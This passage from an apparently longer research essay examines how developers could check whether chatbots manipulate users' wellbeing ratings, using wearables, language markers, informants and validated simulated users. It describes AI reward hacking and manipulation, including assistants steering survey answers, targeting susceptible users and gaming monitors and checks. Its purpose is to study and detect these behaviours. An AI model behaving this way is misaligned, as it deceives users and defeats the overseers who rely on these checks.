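But these records are a poor substitute for asking people how they feel. *MEM-STRESS* cites evidence that bodily and emotional responses to stress correspond only weakly to each other, and that detecting stress in daily life is hard because people differ so much. It makes more sense to compare a person's sleep or heart rate with their own usual level than with other people's.

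The *MEM-STRESS* experiment shows how such data could mislead. For four weeks, 60 adults talked about recent stress with one of two chatbots. One could use data from a ring that tracked the user's sleep, heart rate and activity, while the other remembered only past conversations. Early in the study, people's ratings of how pleasant they felt rose during a session by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale with the first chatbot and 0.8 with the second. But people gave the first rating just after writing about a stressful event, so some of them might have recovered without a chatbot.

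Heart rates in the ring group seemed to support the ratings. They averaged 76.4 beats per minute during conversations, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after. But sitting down to type could produce the same dip, and the researchers didn't adjust for activity. They had readings during only 107 conversations, compared with 290 for the hours before and after, and no heart-rate data for the other group. They sensibly don't attribute the dip, or a slight fall in daily heart rate over the month, to the chatbot.

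Nearly half of the ring users who gave feedback also reported sensor or tracking problems, such as runs recorded as swimming. One said the chatbot had described a good night's sleep as bad, although the ring had scored it highly. An assistant that can read such data could use it to influence ratings, for example by telling people before a survey how well rested they are. It should not have access to data meant for an audit.

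### What users write

Developers already have transcripts, so users' language is the easiest marker to obtain, but the assistant influences it. In *MEM-STRESS*, the chatbot with ring data often talked about the body, and its users wrote more words about bodies and health (1.76% of their words, against 1.45% in the other group). Words expressing distress made up 3.39% in both groups. Some of the difference in body and health words may come from users echoing the chatbot, as in the mindfulness pilot, where people's writing became cheerful more often than their mood improved.

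*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, looked for signs of satisfaction and harm in 36,027 conversational turns from 52 users of Replika, a companion chatbot. The users had taken part in a 21-day randomised study and reported their wellbeing and how much they liked the interactions. The thesis sorted what users and the chatbot wrote into 44 categories and compared these with the users' reports.

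Users' preference for the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. Users with a stronger preference tended to treat the chatbot as someone close and praise it, but they also tended to express emotional distress, criticise themselves harshly and repeat negative thoughts. A largely different set of distress markers was associated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. A developer who looked for language typical of satisfied users might therefore identify some people who were struggling.

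With 52 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.27 to pass a standard significance test, so the study could have missed a weak link between preference and wellbeing. Some of the 44 categories would also match an outcome by chance. The specific markers need testing on other users before anyone relies on them.

The thesis also applied an automatic test to 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis. The test was based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. It reliably flagged bad replies to a crisis, but it was inconsistent about milder distress and almost never flagged flattery. An assistant that gradually made someone's situation worse could pass a test like this on most days.

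### When the check becomes a target

These checks lose much of their value if training rewards the assistant for passing them. Sleep may track wellbeing now because people who are doing well tend to sleep well. If longer sleep earned a reward, an assistant could encourage people with insomnia to lie still in bed, which a tracker might mistake for sleep. If informant reports earned a reward, it could suggest that users ring their sister whenever they have good news. That would often be kind, but the sister would hear less about the bad weeks. Similarly, Meta's model predicted heart reactions very well until the chatbot was trained on its predictions and began filling its replies with goodbyes.

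A developer can cause a milder form of this problem even without using the check as a reward. Suppose a manipulative model has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck, and the developer keeps adjusting and retesting it until a version passes. The chance that at least one version passes within 20 attempts is 64%. The developer should count every attempt and save one check for the version it intends to release.

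### The cost to privacy

Continuous sensing is the most intrusive option. The ring in *MEM-STRESS* produced about 160 measurements per person per day. The paper recommends collecting only the data a system uses and letting people see and delete it, and notes that some mental health apps have passed users' data to other companies without saying so. Phone records of social contact would reveal things about friends who never agreed to take part.

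An informant answers only a few questions, but learns that the user talks to an assistant and that someone is studying how the user's life is going. More than half of the informants in the exercise trial were romantic partners. For the woman with the controlling partner, a survey sent to him would be worthless as a check and might put her in danger. Users should choose their own informant and be allowed to name nobody.

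Since the alarm needs only hundreds or a few thousand informants, a developer doesn't have to monitor everyone. It could pay a panel of volunteers, assign them to models at random and keep their data away from the assistant and the training team. Volunteers may be more open or more contented than other users, so the panel could miss harm to people who wouldn't volunteer. Still, a panel seems better than tracking the sleep and friendships of millions of people to check their survey ratings.

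## Can simulated users reveal these effects before deployment?

Simulated users are language models that play users and give ratings. They can't yet reliably show how much a conversation would change people's life-satisfaction ratings. Current models can predict which groups of people are more satisfied on average, but their answers vary too little, and they often react differently from people to question order and wording.

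Developers use simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive to study. Williams and colleagues used them to train a model that learned to target susceptible users, and Liang and colleagues used them to train chatbots on ratings given in hindsight. A developer might also use them to check an assistant for manipulation before releasing it.

That check needs simulated users whose ratings shift with context about as much as people's do. Suppose a chat about happy memories would raise people's ratings by 0.2 of a rung. If the same chat doesn't change the simulated ratings, the developer will see no problem, and the assistant may later learn from real users to steer conversations toward happy memories. If the chat raises the simulated ratings by 0.9, a test will exaggerate the danger, and training on those ratings will strongly encourage a habit that has a much smaller effect on people.

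### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to an AI agent. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people, less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake, and more favourable in their ratings of it. Overall ratings from GPT-5.1, one of the simulators, were too high by 18% of the scale's length. An error like this would cancel out when a developer compared two assistants if it were constant, but not if it depended on what the assistants said.

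*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user.

Real users also notice problems that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 examples of people correcting or questioning a chatbot's reply. They had two models revise each reply with and without that feedback. The larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller one improved from 26% to 53%.

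In some cases, only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. A third model chose the fixed revision as better in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are rough because a model also judged which replies were fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. Still, a model that can't detect a flaw in a reply will probably also miss it when simulating a user.

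### Changes in wording and order

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways that change people's answers, such as the order of the options or a wording that invites agreement. Others differed only in misspellings, which don't change people's answers. No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five kinds of bias, and every model reacted to misspellings. Compared with the base versions, chat models trained on human feedback were generally less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to misspellings.

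In the experiment most relevant to life satisfaction, people rate their relationship and their life in either order. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave it to GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They measured the order effect with q, the difference between the correlations in the two orders after a standard transformation. A positive q means the two ratings were more closely related when the relationship question came first.

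| Who answered | Order effect (q) |
|---|---|
| People in the 1991 study | 0.48 |
| People in the large replication | −0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 |

As in the replication, question order made little difference for GPT-3.5. But the model didn't answer the questions as people do. Its two answers were negatively correlated, so in runs where it reported a better relationship, it tended to report a worse life. People's answers were positively correlated in both orders.

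Park and colleagues tried 14 experiments on GPT-3.5. In six of them, it gave almost the same answer every time. It reproduced three of the other eight original effects. One effect was 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 in the human replication. When a simulator's answers hardly vary, a small difference can look enormous in standard deviations, so comparisons with people should use points on the scale.

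Newer models can have the same problem. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) found that a small Qwen model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of 18 question pairs, which left too little variation to study.

Models can also show order effects whose causes differ from those in people. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made 22 models answer "yes" or "no" to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed their answer to another question on the same topic. Across 3,600 question pairs, the first answer influenced the second in every model. In one model, changing only the standing instructions reversed the internal mechanism behind the influence. Armstrong did not compare the models with people, but an effect that depends on a developer's instructions is a poor substitute for a human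 one.

### A match on average

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful comparisons, though it concerned housing. It used answers from 843 Americans who were asked, in random order, how much they would support affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. Support was lower for the closer project, and on a four-point scale the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than renters.

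Of eight models, only Qwen 2.5 14B, with a difference of 0.242, came close enough to the human result to pass a test specified in advance. It came this close partly because its errors cancelled out. Its difference was much too small among Republicans (0.044, against 0.335 for humans) and too large among Independents (0.500, against 0.326). Within groups of similar people, the variance of its answers was typically about a tenth of the human variance.

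Reversing the order of the two distances changed Qwen's result by 0.367, more than the effect it was supposed to reproduce. In people, order changed the result by only about 0.04, which could have been chance. Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people, but a developer who saw only the average would not have known that order affected Qwen's result.

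There is less evidence about mood. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a method that adds an emotion to a short first-person story, which a model then judges. The emotion is in the story, whereas playing people sad music before a survey is meant to change the respondents' own mood. None of the studies cited here put a simulated respondent in a good or bad mood and then asked about life satisfaction.

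### Predicting how satisfied people are

Researchers have tested more thoroughly whether language models can predict life satisfaction from a description of someone's circumstances and attitudes. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical model. The errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below.

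Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people. People's ratings rose by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models' predictions rose by a similar 0.24 to 0.28 points. But within income groups, the predictions were 24% to 60% less spread out than the real ratings.

These models did well at estimating something like L, how people usually judge their lives. But manipulation works through C, the effect of the conditions under which people are asked, and neither study varied those conditions. Because the spread is narrow, there are also too few very dissatisfied simulated users, whose ratings have the most room to rise.

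### Reciting an experiment or reproducing it

A simulator might repeat the result of a famous experiment, match the average shift in people's answers, or reproduce whose answers shift and by how much. A developer needs a simulator with the third ability to study an assistant that adapts to each user.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for recitation using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people's answers followed a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when Bose presented the task as routine, but it followed the group 83.3% of the time when the instructions named the experiment.

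When Llama 3.3 70B was told the experiment's name and given an agreeable personality, it conformed 46.2% of the time, which looks fairly human. The rate fell to 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. The symbols were harder for the Llama models, which complicates the comparison, but the drop suggests that the model was mostly repeating a result from its training data.

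Memorization of published results can't explain every accurate prediction. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes a model whose predictions of 476 experimental effects correlated at 0.85 with the human results, even for studies that were not public when the model was trained. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models fail in situations too far from their training data. Both could be right, since new survey experiments often resemble old ones.

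Even so, a model that predicts many real effects may also predict many false ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 156 published studies. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. They also tended to exaggerate effect sizes.

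Reproducing which people's ratings shift is even harder. In Gallup's surveys, a question about the direction of the country lowered life ratings only among people who disapproved of that direction. By contrast, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports that all 114 of its simulated workers answered a questionnaire more favourably when their workplace was described as supportive. Six working conditions changed at once, so most real workers might do the same, but probably not all of them. If all simulated users react alike, an assistant gains nothing by choosing whom to target, so the developer won't see targeted manipulation.

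### When the famous result was wrong

Models' training data probably includes many accounts of the 1983 weather experiment. A simulated user could therefore rate its life 1.7 points lower on a rainy day, although later studies of people found almost no effect. The developer would then worry about remarks that have little effect on real users. A newer model may also have been trained on reports of the failed replications and show no effect, but it too would be repeating published findings.

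Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave models fabricated research papers linking life satisfaction to things like having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models shifted their predictions to match, and the shift reversed when the papers reported the opposite. The papers were in the prompt, so this doesn't prove that findings in training data have the same effect, but it makes that more plausible.

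A validation test can repeat the same mistake. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) sensibly want simulated respondents to show context effects as large as those in humans. But their example is the 1991 marriage experiment, so a simulator that answered like the people in the later replication would fail the test. They do recommend using large replications where these exist.

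### A validation procedure

A developer could avoid most of these problems by running new experiments on people and simulators together:

1. Choose at least three manipulations: one that reliably changes people's answers, one that shouldn't, such as a few misspellings, and one that nobody has published. Keep the unpublished one and its results offline until the test is over.
2. Decide in advance how close the simulator must come, and which groups of people to compare.
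3. Randomly assign people to receive each manipulation or not, then ask the life-satisfaction question.
4. Run the same experiment on the simulator, with the same wording, order and scale. Don't ask it to explain its answer first unless people had to, because Cai and colleagues found that this changed 21% to 35% of answers.
5. Compare the size of each effect in points, with its interval, then the spread of answers and the effect in each group.
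6. Repeat the test with different standing instructions, and again whenever the model changes.

Suppose the developer will accept a difference of up to 0.1 of a rung between the simulated and human effects. The simulator passes only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin. These are invented results for a chat about happy memories, with about 6,900 people in each group and enough simulated runs to make their own random error negligible:

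| Who answered | Effect on rating | Difference from people (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | – | – |
| Simulator A | 0.23 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) | Passes |
| Simulator B | 0.00 | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | Hides the effect |
| Simulator C | 0.90 | 0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | Exaggerates the effect |

With a sample that large, a perfect simulator has about an 80% chance of passing if ratings have a standard deviation of 2 rungs. With 100 people per group, simulator B's interval would run from about −0.67 to 0.27, which includes zero, so a developer who checked only for a significant difference would wrongly accept the simulator.

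Another difficulty, Kutzner and colleagues point out, is that changing the prompt can change the kind of person the model simulates. With human participants, random assignment gives both groups similar lives on average. But a model that reads a chat about a wonderful holiday may start simulating someone richer. Its rating would then rise because the simulated person has a better life, which is a change in L, not a context effect. Giving both versions of the prompt the same detailed profile, including income and recent events, should reduce this problem.

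### Uses for simulators that pass or fail

A simulator that passes its validation test can help a developer screen many versions of an assistant and choose which to test on people. The test result applies only to that version of the simulator and to conversations and users similar to those tested. It doesn't make the simulated ratings safe to use as a reward, because training could produce replies unlike any in the test.

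A simulator that fails is still useful for finding software faults and suggesting manipulations to try on people. The developer can also plant a known effect, for example by adding 0.3 to simulated ratings after any mention of a happy memory, and then check whether the assistant learns to exploit it during training and whether monitoring detects this. This test couldn't show that happy memories affect people's ratings by that much.

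Hullman and colleagues also describe ways to correct simulated answers with human ones. In the simplest, the developer measures the simulator's average error on conversations that people have also rated, then subtracts it from the simulated average for a larger set. This can remove the bias if the human-rated conversations are a random sample of the larger set. But if the simulator poorly predicts how people's ratings differ, the developer needs almost as many people as without it and saves little money.
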